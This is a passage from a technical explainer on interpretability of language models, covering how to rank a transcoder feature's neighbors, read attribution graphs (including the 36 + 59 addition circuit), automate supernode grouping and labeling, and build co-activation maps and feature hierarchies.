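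Inhibition is a more serious problem, because a perfect inhibitor gets a score of zero. Suppose other inputs would make $T$ fire with strength 3, but an inhibitor with a weight of −1 fires with strength 5. The total is −2, so $T$ stays at zero. If this happens every time the inhibitor fires, the two features are never active together, and both ERA and TWERA are zero. Turner and colleagues instead measure the effectiveness of weights into features by calculating how strongly the target would have fired without the connection. In this example $T$ would have fired with strength 3, so the measure includes the inhibitor's effect.

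They report that effectiveness and expected attribution otherwise give similar results, and they doubt that a more refined score would help much. But the version of expected attribution they compared already included this correction for weights into features. The similarity is therefore good evidence for using attribution to find features that excite a target, but much weaker evidence for using plain TWERA to find features that inhibit it.

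Effectiveness and helpfulness take little compute for weights to logits, but Turner and colleagues don't expect them to scale well to the other connections of the largest models. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares ranking methods on the toy model of Olah and colleagues by keeping only the top-ranked weights under each method and measuring the remaining network's loss. The results favor learning which weights to keep over using a fixed formula, though the toy network has only 128 features and a dictionary can have millions.

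### Choosing a ranking and a number of neighbors

Effectiveness is the best choice for connections from a feature to output tokens, since it is practical to compute and discounts tokens the model would never predict. TWERA is a reasonable default for excitatory connections between features in a large model. Goel and colleagues found that neighbors chosen by TWERA modestly improve predictions of which feature will steer a model. Inhibitors need a separate list, which an interpreter can start from the largest negative virtual weights and then check by ablation. Raw virtual weights are also the right starting point when no suitable corpus exists or when rare inputs are the main concern.

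If a description only has to cover one task, leaving out features that are inactive on that task may be enough. Ameisen and colleagues did this for two-digit addition, keeping only features active on at least 10 of 10,000 problems. Most of the remaining virtual weights made sense without further correction.

The number of neighbors to include depends on whether the description must explain everything the feature does or only identify it. A full explanation may need hundreds. In the tiny model, each feature has 4,096 weights to logits, and keeping 2.4% of them would leave about 100.

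A few connections can be enough to identify a feature. Dunefsky and colleagues tried to work out what randomly chosen GPT-2 features respond to without looking at the text that activates them. On one prompt, the features that contributed most to the chosen feature responded to a semicolon at the current token, a year just before it, a surname before that, and an opening parenthesis further back. The researchers guessed that the chosen feature fires on semicolons in citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", and its top activating examples confirmed this.

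A rough calculation also suggests that a short list of relations can be enough to identify a feature. If each relation is true of one feature in a hundred, and the relations are independent, a description with four relations would fit about 0.3 features by chance in a dictionary of 30 million, and one with five would fit about 0.003. Real relations are not independent, because similar features share many neighbors, so a description needs more than five and should include those that distinguish the feature from the ones most similar to it. Drori expects connections to make features clearly easier to understand only when there are fewer than about 20. A sensible first draft therefore lists ten to twenty neighbors, including any important inhibitors, and counts features for elephants, lizards and cats as one neighbor if they play the same part.

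## Reading a feature's neighbors in an attribution graph

Ranking a feature's neighbors over a corpus shows which ones matter on average, but not which ones act together. A feature might activate only when two of its inputs are active at once, or take input from one group of features in legal documents and from another in code. An attribution graph shows how the neighbors combine on a single prompt, with an *edge* for each contribution from one node to another.

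### Building a graph for one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and the divisors that normalization applies to the residual stream. They then replace the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, hold the attention patterns and divisors at their recorded values, and add back whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. The output of this *local replacement model* matches the original model's output exactly on this prompt, although the steps in between may differ.

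With attention and normalization frozen, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's own threshold. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is therefore a simple product:

$$E_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}.$$

Here $a_s$ is the strength of the source feature, and $w_{s\to t}$ sums every direct route from its decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector, whether through the residual stream or attention heads. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose a feature fires when its input exceeds 2, and its incoming edges are 1.5, 1.2 and −0.4. The total is 2.3, so it fires. Without the first edge the total would be 0.8, and without the second it would be 1.1, so on this prompt the feature fires only if both are present.

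A node can also affect another indirectly, through features in between. To measure this, Ameisen and colleagues use the same rescaled matrix $A$ as for path lengths, with absolute values and with the connections into each node adding up to 1. Summing the paths of every length gives the *influence* of each node on every other:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I .$$

Because the graph has no cycles, the sum $I + A + A^2 + \cdots$ has finitely many nonzero terms. Multiplying it by $I - A$ cancels every term except $I$, so the sum equals $(I - A)^{-1}$.

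If an output gets 60% of its input from feature $g$ and 40% from feature $f$, and $g$ gets half of its input from $f$ and half from an unexplained source, then the influence of $g$ on the output is 0.6 and the influence of $f$ is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. $f$ has more influence even though its direct edge is smaller. Influence is computed from absolute edge weights, so $f$ would have the same score if it excited the output directly and inhibited it through $g$. Influence is therefore useful for deciding which nodes to examine, but the signs in a description should come from the original edges.

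### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output logits and keep the top ones, which by default account for about 80% of the total. They then remove weak edges in a similar way. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. For one prompt that ends partway through an acronym, they compared four cut-offs:

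| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is roughly the share of the nodes' input that comes from nodes still in the graph, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more.

This way of pruning works for explaining the model's answer, but it can remove the wrong nodes when the goal is to describe a feature, because a neighbor that strongly excites the feature will disappear if the feature itself has little effect on the answer. The matrix $B$ has an entry for every pair of nodes, so an interpreter can use it to rank nodes by their influence on the feature rather than on the output.

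A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, many with similar roles. Ameisen and colleagues had the model complete the acronym for a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group". Three features fired on "Digital", each responding to the word in different contexts or with different capitalization. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, and all three features excite the same later nodes, so the researchers treated them as one *supernode*.

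Researchers group features into supernodes by hand, and generally want the members to excite one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. Membership also depends on the prompt. For example, in a graph about which sport Michael Jordan plays, the supernode for Michael Jordan includes a feature that fires more strongly on the word "synergy" than on his name. A supernode's label therefore describes what its members do together on one prompt, and can poorly describe what any one of them does on other prompts.

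### How 36 + 59 becomes 95

In the graph for "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the computation splits into parallel paths. Some carry the approximate size of the numbers, with features for numbers near 30 and near 59 leading to a feature for sums near 92. Another path carries the last digits through the 6 + 9 feature, which Ameisen and colleagues call a *lookup table* feature. The paths meet at features for sums ending in 95, which promote the answer.

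The last-digit path identifies the 6 + 9 feature by its place between known neighbors:

$$\text{ends in 6} \rightarrow x, \qquad \text{ends in 9} \rightarrow x, \qquad x \rightarrow \text{sum ends in 5}.$$

The features for the two digits might seem able to excite the feature for sums ending in 5 directly, with nothing in between. A short calculation rules this out. Suppose a feature takes input only from features that each respond to one of the two numbers. Its total input for last digits $p$ and $q$ then has the form

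$$h(p,q) = u(p) + v(q) + c,$$

where $u$ depends only on the first number and $v$ only on the second. To represent sums ending in 5, the feature has to fire on both 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. But

$$h(6,9) + h(7,8) = u(6)+v(9)+u(7)+v(8)+2c = h(6,8) + h(7,9).$$

If both terms on the left exceed the feature's threshold, at least one term on the right must exceed it too. So the feature would also fire on 6 + 8 or 7 + 9, whose sums end in 4 and 6. Ameisen and colleagues call this the *parallelogram constraint*. It holds for the model's own neurons as well as for transcoder features, because both apply a threshold to a sum of inputs.

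A lookup feature can satisfy the constraint. If $u(6)$ and $v(9)$ are 1, every other value is 0, and the threshold is 1.5, the feature fires on 6 + 9 and on no other pair. A later feature can add the outputs of several lookup features. This matches the virtual weights, in which features for numbers ending in 5 take input from features for 6 + 9, 7 + 8 and other pairs whose sums end in 5.

The constraint proves that some intermediate step has to exist, but the description of that step as a table of digit pairs comes from the graph. If a single feature fired on both 36 + 59 and 59 + 36, and took its input directly from features for the separate numbers, it would also have to fire when both numbers end in 6, when both end in 9, or in both cases. The description "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9" could therefore be wrong, and is worth checking on 36 + 46 and 39 + 59.

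Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by reversing the sign of one supernode's activity at a time. Reversing the "ends in 6" features weakened the rest of the last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact. The model then answered 98 with high confidence. The tens digit stayed the same while the last digit changed, which is good evidence that separate paths determine them.

The experiment doesn't support the idea that the model adds the remaining digit to itself. That would explain the 8, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. But since 6 + 6 ends in 2, it also predicts that reversing the "ends in 9" features would give 92, and the model answered 91. Reversing the 6 + 9 features spread the model's answer over a range of about five numbers. The model lost the last digit but kept the approximate size of the sum, which fits the features' described role.

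### Automating the grouping and the labels

A researcher can take one to two hours to fully annotate one graph by hand, according to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026). In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automate both the grouping and the labeling. They mainly study Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and use its MLP neurons as nodes, though the method can also use transcoder features.

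ADAG gives each neuron an *attribution profile* for each prompt, which consists of two lists. The first records how much of the neuron's activity comes from each prompt token, and the second records how much the neuron contributes to each of the leading output logits. For a neuron with activity $m$, an input token with embedding $\mathbf{x}_i$ and an output logit $\ell_j$, the entries are

$$\mathbf{x}_i \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial \mathbf{x}_i} \qquad\text{and}\qquad m\,\frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial m}.$$

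The derivatives come from a version of the model with its nonlinear steps frozen, much as in the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues.

Two neurons belong together if both of their lists are similar. Arora and colleagues compute a cosine similarity for the input lists, $p$, and another for the output lists, $q$. They set negative values to zero and combine the two with the harmonic mean, $2pq/(p+q)$. If $p$ is 0.9 and $q$ is 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5, but the harmonic mean is 0.18. Two neurons that respond to the same tokens but push the output in opposite directions score zero. Arora and colleagues then average each pair's scores over all the prompts on which both neurons appear and use the averages to cluster the neurons.

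The researchers tested this method on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" With 64 clusters, almost no pair of neurons in the same cluster had completely opposed effects on the output. Standard clustering methods, applied to the two lists joined end to end, grouped such opposites in 10% to 23% of pairs. The researchers had to choose the number of clusters themselves.

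To label a cluster, one language model writes a description and another uses it to predict the entries in the cluster's profile. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual entries. Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with an expert's on eight supernodes that people had already assembled for the Dallas question:

| Part of the profile | Expert's descriptions | Language model's descriptions |
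| --- | --- | --- |
| Input tokens | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| Output logits | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The language model matched the expert on inputs and did much better on outputs. The comparison favors it somewhat, because it wrote 20 descriptions of each supernode and only the highest-scoring one counted. Eight supernodes from one circuit are also a small sample.

Ablation gives stronger evidence that some of the clusters do what their labels suggest. Llama normally answers the Dallas question with "Austin" at a probability of 96.5%. When Arora and colleagues ablated a cluster labeled "capital city first token", the top answer became "Texas", at 93.4%. The model still identified the state but no longer produced its capital. Ablating a cluster labeled "Dallas Texas" reduced "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1% and "Atlanta" to 11.8%. Atlanta is a state capital and "Oklahoma" could be the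 start of "Oklahoma City", which is what we would expect if the model lost the information about the state but still produced a capital. Ablating an inhibitory cluster for southern capitals raised "Austin" to 98.4%.

Labels were less reliable when the researchers repeated the experiment on the larger model Qwen3 32B. Ablating one cluster, labeled "Sacramento S-capitals", reduced "Austin" to 1%, while ablating most of the other clusters left "Austin" above 99%. The label seems irrelevant to Dallas, but the researchers interpret the cluster as a broad one for capitals. The label describes the examples with the largest scores but not the cluster's more general role.

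### Why nearby text is not enough

Arora and colleagues also used the profiles to measure how far back in the text a neuron's causes lie. They took 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama, found the text that activated each one most strongly, and traced the activity back to individual tokens, leaving out the marker that begins every text. The eight preceding tokens largely accounted for a neuron's activity only in the first three layers. In later layers, an increasing share came from earlier text.

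Effects can also reach later tokens. When researchers looked for the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a correct prediction, more than half the time they found it at an earlier token than the one where the model made the prediction.

A snippet that marks only the token where a feature fires can therefore leave out the words that caused it to fire, and a list of directly promoted tokens can leave out the feature's effect on later predictions. These measurements are of neurons, so the distances may differ for transcoder features, but the problem is likely to remain because attention moves information between positions in both cases.

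An attribution profile relates a feature to distant tokens but leaves out the features in between. On 36 + 59, the 6 + 9 feature and the feature for sums ending in 5 both depend on the last digits of the two numbers, and both promote 95. Comparing their profiles on other problems would distinguish them, because 37 + 58 should activate only the feature for sums ending in 5. With only one prompt, an interpreter needs the edges between features to see which comes first.

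### Grouping features without their connections

Patel and colleagues tried a simpler method on Gemma-2-2B. A language model describes each transcoder feature from five text examples and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses, then groups the features by these descriptions. It is also given the prompt and Gemma's likely answers, but not the features' layers, token positions or the attributions between them. Annotating a graph costs between a few cents and about 60 cents.

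The method's groups look at least as coherent as those made by people. In one test, a judge model had to pick which one of ten features belonged to a given group. It succeeded 83% of the time when the method grouped the 100 most influential features, and 67% of the time for groups made by people. However, the test favors the method because it relies on the same kind of text descriptions that the method used to form its groups. The capital questions provide better evidence. In 97 of 100 graphs, the method found a group for the unstated state or country, and suppressing such groups generally made the right answer less likely.

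The method failed to find the mechanism for addition. Patel and colleagues ran it on about 200 problems and asked a language model to classify the names of the resulting 1,885 groups. Only 12 names referred to a step in the arithmetic. Most of the others referred to digits and symbols in the prompt, or to number outputs in general. But when the researchers repeated the ten-way test on 20 of these graphs, the judge was right 87% of the time, so a group can evidently be coherent without corresponding to a step in the computation.

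Arora and colleagues did better at finding arithmetic structure when they applied ADAG to all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Some of its clusters respond to even sums, and one responds mainly to sums near 40 or 140. This suggests that attributions contain information that text descriptions miss, although the two studies used different models and different kinds of node. The clusters' causal role is less clear, because ablating or doubling any single cluster on 18 + 24 left the model's top answer at 42. Several clusters may contribute to the answer in parallel.

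A third method groups features by how they respond to new prompts. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, have a language model write four or five short prompts about the concepts in the original prompt, then record where each feature fires. One feature fires on "is" in the Dallas prompt. In the new prompts it also fires on "the" and "as", always just before "capital", so fixed rules label it "Say (capital)" rather than as a feature for "is". Other rules identify features for a particular word, for a family of related words, and for a relation or context.

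They tested the groups by trying to swap one US state for another. For each pair, they suppressed some or all of the groups for the first state's city, name and capital, and amplified the matching groups from the second state's graph. The model switched to the second state's capital for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs. Random features, matched for number and layer, worked for only 0.7%. Features chosen to have the same total influence worked for 4.2%, so a high influence score evidently shows that a node matters, but not what it contributes.

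The gap is convincing because the steering strength was also tuned for the controls. But the amplified groups often included features for the answer itself, which could produce the right capital even if the method had misidentified the features for the state. Success also varied by subject, from 78% for book authors to 19% for painters' first names.

None of these three methods forms its groups from the direct edges between features. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features by their edges, but found no automatic method that produced all the groupings they needed. An interpreter who wants to describe a feature by its neighbors still has to read many of those edges by hand.

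### What the graph leaves out

Error nodes represent what the transcoder failed to reconstruct. They have edges to later nodes but no incoming edges, so the graph doesn't show what caused them. In one example, a user asks for malware in text with scrambled letters and capitals, and the model refuses. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph can't show what activated the refusal features. A description of a feature should therefore state how much of its input comes from error nodes. If half does, a list of the feature's exciting neighbors covers at most half of what makes it fire.

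An attribution graph shows what attention heads carry from one token to another, but not why they attend to the tokens they do. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a passage about visiting "Aunt Sally" by repeating "Sally" after the second "Aunt". The graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word instead of another, which is the main thing to explain.

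Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill in much of this gap. An attention head scores each pair of positions by comparing a *query*, from the position that receives information, with a *key*, from the position that may supply it. If $\mathbf{x}_q$ and $\mathbf{x}_k$ are the residual streams at the two positions, the score is $\mathbf{x}_q^{\top} W_{QK}\,\mathbf{x}_k$. Writing each stream as a sum of features turns the score into a sum over pairs of features:

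$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j} a_i\,a_j\;\mathbf{d}_i^{\top} W_{QK}\,\mathbf{d}_j \;+\; \text{terms for biases and errors}.$$

Here $i$ runs over features at the query position and $j$ over features at the key position. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge to determine which scores to examine.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important heads attend to names, especially names of aunts and uncles. A feature for the name of an aunt or uncle is active on "Sally" because earlier heads have copied information there from the first "Aunt". When Kamath and colleagues removed this feature from the keys of the important heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. In a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, they found that heads attend to the right option partly because "correct answer" features are active on it.

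This kind of connection doesn't fit the arrows used so far, because a feature at one position affects attention only in combination with a feature at another. A description has to name both features and the head that compares them. In a graph with frozen attention, the features that Liu and Deng found to act mainly on attention could seem to have few outgoing connections.

The method also has drawbacks. To keep track of individual heads, Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer instead of transcoders. Effects that pass through an MLP layer are then nonlinear, so some edges may hold only very close to the original prompt. The scores also don't fully determine attention, because a high score at one position reduces the attention that others receive.

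**Features that did not fire.** An attribution graph normally includes only active features, so it leaves out those that were suppressed, even though inhibition can be the most important part of an explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when the model recognizes a name. When it answers a question about Michael Jordan, these features are inactive and don't appear in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing pairs of prompts, such as one about Jordan and one about an invented "Michael Batkin", and focusing on features active in at least one prompt of each pair. The same comparison can reveal the inhibitors that TWERA misses, if the interpreter can think of a suitable second prompt.

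An edge depends on how strongly the source feature fired and where the model attended, so the same two features can have a strong edge in one prompt's graph and none in another's. On 36 + 59, the feature for sums ending in 5 takes lookup input only from the 6 + 9 feature, so someone who saw only that graph could mistake the sum feature for a second 6 + 9 feature. On 37 + 58, the 7 + 8 feature should excite the sum feature, and the 6 + 9 feature should be inactive. On 36 + 58, neither the 6 + 9 feature nor the sum feature should fire. Graphs for a few prompts like these, each changing one or two digits, can distinguish closely related roles better than many graphs for similar prompts.

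## Mapping which features fire together

Attribution graphs cover one prompt at a time. To get an overview of thousands of features, researchers count which ones fire together across a corpus and draw the result as a map. Counting requires only a record of when each feature was active, so it takes much less computation than tracing influence, but the resulting links have no direction.

### From activations to a map

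The counts depend on the unit of text in which two features both have to fire. A feature for "Hong" and a feature for "Kong" might never fire on the same token, but both fire in almost every sentence that mentions the city. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom (2024), in *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, counted features that fire on the same token. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, used blocks of 256 tokens. Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, started with the sentences of a biology textbook and treated a feature as present in a paragraph or chapter if it fired in any sentence there.

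The next step is to turn each activation into "on" or "off". Li and colleagues counted a feature as on if its strength exceeded 1, and Clarke and colleagues used 1.5 for GPT-2 small, which leaves out weak and noisy activity. The result is a table $X$ of ones and zeros, with a row for each unit of text and a column for each feature. Multiplying it by its own transpose gives the co-activation matrix

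$$C = X^{\top}X .$$

The entry $C_{ij}$ is the number of units in which features $i$ and $j$ are both on, and $C_{ii}$ is the number in which feature $i$ is on.

These raw counts favor features that fire often. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 blocks, an unnamed feature is on in 100 of them, and a very common feature is on in 9,000:

| | Common feature on | Common feature off | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
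| Unnamed feature on | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Unnamed feature off | 8,910 | 990 | 9,900 |
| Total | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The common feature is on in 90% of the unnamed feature's blocks, but it is also on in 90% of the other blocks, so it would seem to accompany any feature in the dictionary just as often. Suppose a rare feature is on in 80 blocks, 60 of which also contain the unnamed feature. It shares fewer blocks with the unnamed feature than the common one does, but it is on in 60% of the unnamed feature's blocks and only 0.2% of the rest.

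Three measures correct for frequency. Write $m_{11}$ for the number of units in which both features are on, $m_{00}$ for neither, $m_{10}$ and $m_{01}$ for only one, and $N$ for all units. The *phi coefficient* is the ordinary correlation between two on-off variables:

$$\phi = \frac{m_{11}m_{00}-m_{10}m_{01}}{\sqrt{C_{ii}\,(N-C_{ii})\,C_{jj}\,(N-C_{jj})}} .$$

*Jaccard similarity* divides the units in which both are on by those in which at least one is. *Pointwise mutual information* (PMI) is the logarithm of how many times more often the two fire together than they would if they were independent:

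$$J = \frac{C_{ij}}{C_{ii}+C_{jj}-C_{ij}}, \qquad \mathrm{PMI} = \log\frac{N\,C_{ij}}{C_{ii}\,C_{jj}} .$$

| Score with the unnamed feature | Common feature | Rare feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw count | 90 | 60 |
| Phi | 0 | 0.67 |
| Jaccard | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| PMI (natural logarithm) | 0 | 4.3 |

All three put the rare feature first, but each has a weakness. PMI overrates coincidences. A feature that fires in only one block would score 4.6 if the unnamed feature also fired there. Jaccard doesn't correct for chance overlap, so two unrelated features score about 0.33 if each is on in half of all blocks, but close to zero if both are rare. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) deals with this by comparing each feature's Jaccard score with the scores of random sets of the same size. Phi handles both cases better, but it stays low when one feature fires in far fewer blocks than the other.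 A feature that is on in 10 of the unnamed feature's blocks and nowhere else gets a phi of only 0.31.

Some features should be left out before clustering. In Gemma-2-2B, Clarke and colleagues found that the start-of-text marker alone produced strong co-activation, so they ignored special tokens. Winnicki and colleagues removed features that weren't specific to biology, partly by comparing the textbook with one on world history and one on geology.

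The last step is to group the features. Clarke and colleagues deleted weak links until no connected group had more than 200 members. Li and colleagues used spectral clustering, which splits the features into a chosen number of groups so that most strong links fall inside a group. Because the researcher chooses the cut-off or the number of groups, the boundaries between groups may not match real divisions in the model.

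### What the main maps found

Li and colleagues mapped about 16,000 features from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, using 50,000 documents. When they split the features into two groups of roughly equal size, one was more active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. When they used three groups, the prose group split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for longer texts such as scientific papers.

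Li and colleagues then tested whether features that fire together also have similar decoder vectors. They clustered the features again, this time by the angles between those vectors, and compared the result with the grouping by co-activation. The two groupings matched best when they measured co-activation with phi, one of five measures they tried, and that match was 954 standard deviations better than chance. A classifier could also predict a feature's co-activation group from its decoder vector, 74 standard deviations better than from random vectors. The relationship is real but not necessarily strong, since with thousands of features even a modest relationship would be many standard deviations from chance. It was weaker in the model's first layer. Li and colleagues don't explain why the relationship exists.

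Features are less connected at the level of single tokens, where Clarke and colleagues found that most features in GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B belong to no cluster. A small fraction of pairs fire together more often than chance predicts, and many fire together less often. One cluster in Gemma-2-2B fires on the word "of" in expressions of quantity. It has a feature for "some of" and another for "all of", and both fire on phrases in between. When the "some of" feature is stronger, the phrase tends to be one like "many of", and when the "all of" feature is stronger, it tends to be one like "almost all of". Another cluster, in GPT-2 small, separates uses of "how". Several of its features fire at once when the text could be read as a question or a statement, as with "how I train you".

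In the biology map of Winnicki and colleagues, the chapters on inheritance, biotechnology, the endocrine system and the respiratory system each activate a different region, and sections of the respiratory chapter activate different parts of one region. The layout didn't use chapter labels, but the filter that selected the features took into account whether they were concentrated in particular chapters, so some of the match between regions and chapters comes from the filter.

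Features can also be compared by the text around their activations. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026) builds a graph for each of 2,048 features in GPT-2 small. The nodes are the 30 tokens that appear most often near the feature's strong activations, and a link joins two tokens that appear there together at least three times. The paper compares the graphs using an adapted version of the Weisfeiler–Lehman method, which repeatedly updates each node's label using the labels of its neighbors. Two features count as similar if their graphs end up with similar collections of labels, even if the tokens differ.

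The researchers sorted the features into ten clusters and measured *purity*, the share of features whose type matches the most common type in their cluster. The types were coarse: mostly symbols, mostly letters, mostly digits, or mixed.

| What the clustering compared | Overall purity |
| --- | --- |
| Plain counts of nearby tokens | 0.854 |
| Token graphs | 0.760 |
| Decoder vectors | 0.754 |

The plain counts had an advantage because the researchers assigned each feature's type from the same tokens. But the graphs barely beat the decoder vectors, whose score seems no better than you would get by calling every feature "mostly symbols". Unlike the decoder vectors, the graphs isolated one cluster in which just over half of the features were mostly letters. This cluster disappeared when the researchers removed the links, so the links carry some information. On this test, though, an interpreter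 would learn more from the plain counts. The corpus was also small and artificial, with about 79,000 tokens generated from templates.

### Firing together, pointing the same way and causing

Features that are close together on the map tend to fire together, but they don't necessarily have similar directions or affect each other. Each of these three relations can occur without the other two.

In a French sports newspaper, a feature for French text and a feature for football would fire together in almost every block of text. Their decoder vectors could still be perpendicular, and neither would need to affect the other.

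Features that point in similar directions may rarely fire together. Clarke and colleagues trained a simple classifier to find the direction that Gemma-2-2B uses for number words from "one" to "ten". The SAE feature closest to this direction fires most strongly on "one" and rarely fires with nearby features for other number words. All of these features describe the same layer's activations, so none of them excites another there. Their directions are similar because their decoder vectors are similar, but when they fire depends on their encoder vectors and thresholds. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a feature's decoder vector points in the right direction but the feature almost never fires because only a limited number can be active at once and others take those places.

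Like TWERA, a co-activation map doesn't show the causal link between an inhibitor and a target it always silences. The two features never fire together, so the map places them far apart. Their decoder vectors needn't be similar either.

Even among features that fire together, a feature that causes a change in another often has a dissimilar direction. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) studied triples of features in the small model Pythia-160M: one from before an MLP layer, one from the MLP's output and one from after the layer. They ablated the MLP feature and counted the effect as strong if the later feature changed by at least two of its standard deviations. The effect was strong in 38,125 of 262,735 triples. In 88% of those, neither earlier feature had a decoder vector close to the later one's (the threshold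 was a cosine similarity of 0.7). In a partial check on Gemma-3-4B, the share was 54%.

High similarity is still informative when it occurs. When the MLP feature's decoder vector was similar to the later feature's, 70% of triples showed a strong effect, compared with 14.5% overall. The low overall success is less surprising given that virtual weights, which use the later feature's *encoder* vector, would probably have predicted the effects better.

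Co-activation can help researchers decide what to ablate. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, linked features in adjacent layers of Gemma-2-2B if their activity across the tokens of one prompt had a correlation above 0.9. This threshold can be easy to meet, since two features that fire only on the same single token have a correlation of 1. When the researchers ablated the resulting groups, typically only two or three had much effect on the answer. When they suppressed such a group for one country and amplified one for another, the model answered about the second country 96% of the time, compared with 83% when they used only the most influential single features.

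Decoder directions may be more useful than co-activation for predicting how hard a feature is to steer. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly they had to steer a feature to make a model refuse 10 percentage points more requests. Features whose decoder vectors had many close neighbors generally needed less steering, perhaps because pushing along one vector also pushes along its neighbors. Co-activation did not improve the prediction, but Khan and colleagues measured it on only 99 prompts, and many features never fired on any of them.

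### How training shapes the map

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can produce different maps. For example, three features might have decoder vectors $\mathbf{d}_1 = (1, 0)$, $\mathbf{d}_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $\mathbf{d}_3 = (0, 1)$. If each feature's encoder vector equals its decoder vector, an activation of $(2, 0.5)$ gives them scores of 2, 1.9 and 0.5. An SAE that keeps the two highest scores activates features 1 and 2, which point in similar directions and partly account for the same part of the activation.

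*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) introduces an SAE based on *matching pursuit*, which picks features one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before picking the next. It also picks feature 1 first, at strength 2, but subtracting that contribution leaves only $(0, 0.5)$. Feature 2 now scores 0.3 and feature 3 scores 0.5, so it picks feature 3 next. The similar features 1 and 2 no longer fire together, although the activation and the dictionary are the same.

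Tests on vision models showed the same pattern. Vectors in the matching-pursuit dictionaries were more closely aligned than those in standard SAEs, but the features that fired together on any one input were better separated. Two near-duplicate features from such a dictionary could therefore lie far apart on a co-activation map.

Dictionary size also affects the map. Clarke and colleagues compared SAEs with 768 to 49,152 features for one layer of GPT-2 small and found fewer and smaller clusters in the larger ones. The similarity between feature directions can also change with dictionary size. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), features for words that begin with "a" followed by various second letters had a median cosine similarity of 0.14 in a dictionary of about 33,000 features and 0.01 in one of about 131,000, although the larger SAE also allowed twice as many features to be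 active at once.

Training can also merge the features that fire together most. In experiments on artificial data, *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) found that an SAE recovered features separately only if they occurred together less often than a critical rate. The most tightly linked pairs in the model may therefore each appear on the map as a single feature.

### What a region says about an unnamed feature

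When co-occurrence is measured over a sentence or longer, a region of the map mostly indicates topic or type of text. If an unnamed feature falls in the respiratory region of the biology map, an interpreter has a good idea where to look for examples. Membership in the code-and-mathematics group of Li and colleagues' two-part map is much less informative, since it rules out only about half of the dictionary.

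The feature's function is usually harder to infer from these maps. Claude 3.5 Haiku's features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 would probably lie close together on a map of documents, because both fire in text with arithmetic, but they respond to different sums. On a map of tokens, the 6 + 9 feature would lie near the feature for sums ending in 5, but the map would not show that the first excites the second. Winnicki and colleagues built a separate graph from transcoder connections to study such effects.

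Token-level clusters occasionally reveal what a feature does. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, Clarke and colleagues found seven features for the days of the week linked to an eighth that, from its top examples, looked like a second "Tuesday" feature. When they checked which features in the cluster fired on each token, the eighth also fired alongside the features for other days whenever the token had no leading space. From its cluster membership alone, they could have inferred only that the feature was related to days.

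## Placing a feature among broader and narrower ones

The counts behind a co-activation map can also show that one feature is broader than another, even though the map's links have no direction. If nearly every token that activates a feature for tennis also activates a feature for sport, but not the other way round, the tennis feature probably belongs under the sport feature. Researchers call the broader feature the *parent* and the narrower one the *child*. A family like this can define an unnamed feature in the traditional way, by stating what general kind it belongs to and what sets it apart from others of that kind. How well this works depends on how training has divided the work between parent and child.

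### Splitting and absorption

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues described *feature splitting*, in which one feature can become several as a dictionary grows. Their dictionary of 512 features had a single feature for base64 text. In a dictionary of 4,096 features for the same layer, three features shared this text. One fired mainly on letters, one on digits, and one on strings that encode ordinary readable text. The larger dictionary kept no general base64 feature, so an interpreter with only that dictionary would find the three narrower features but no broader one to place them under.

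Larger dictionaries also contain features that smaller ones lack. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features for one layer of GPT-2 small. In the larger dictionary, 657 features, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match in the smaller one.

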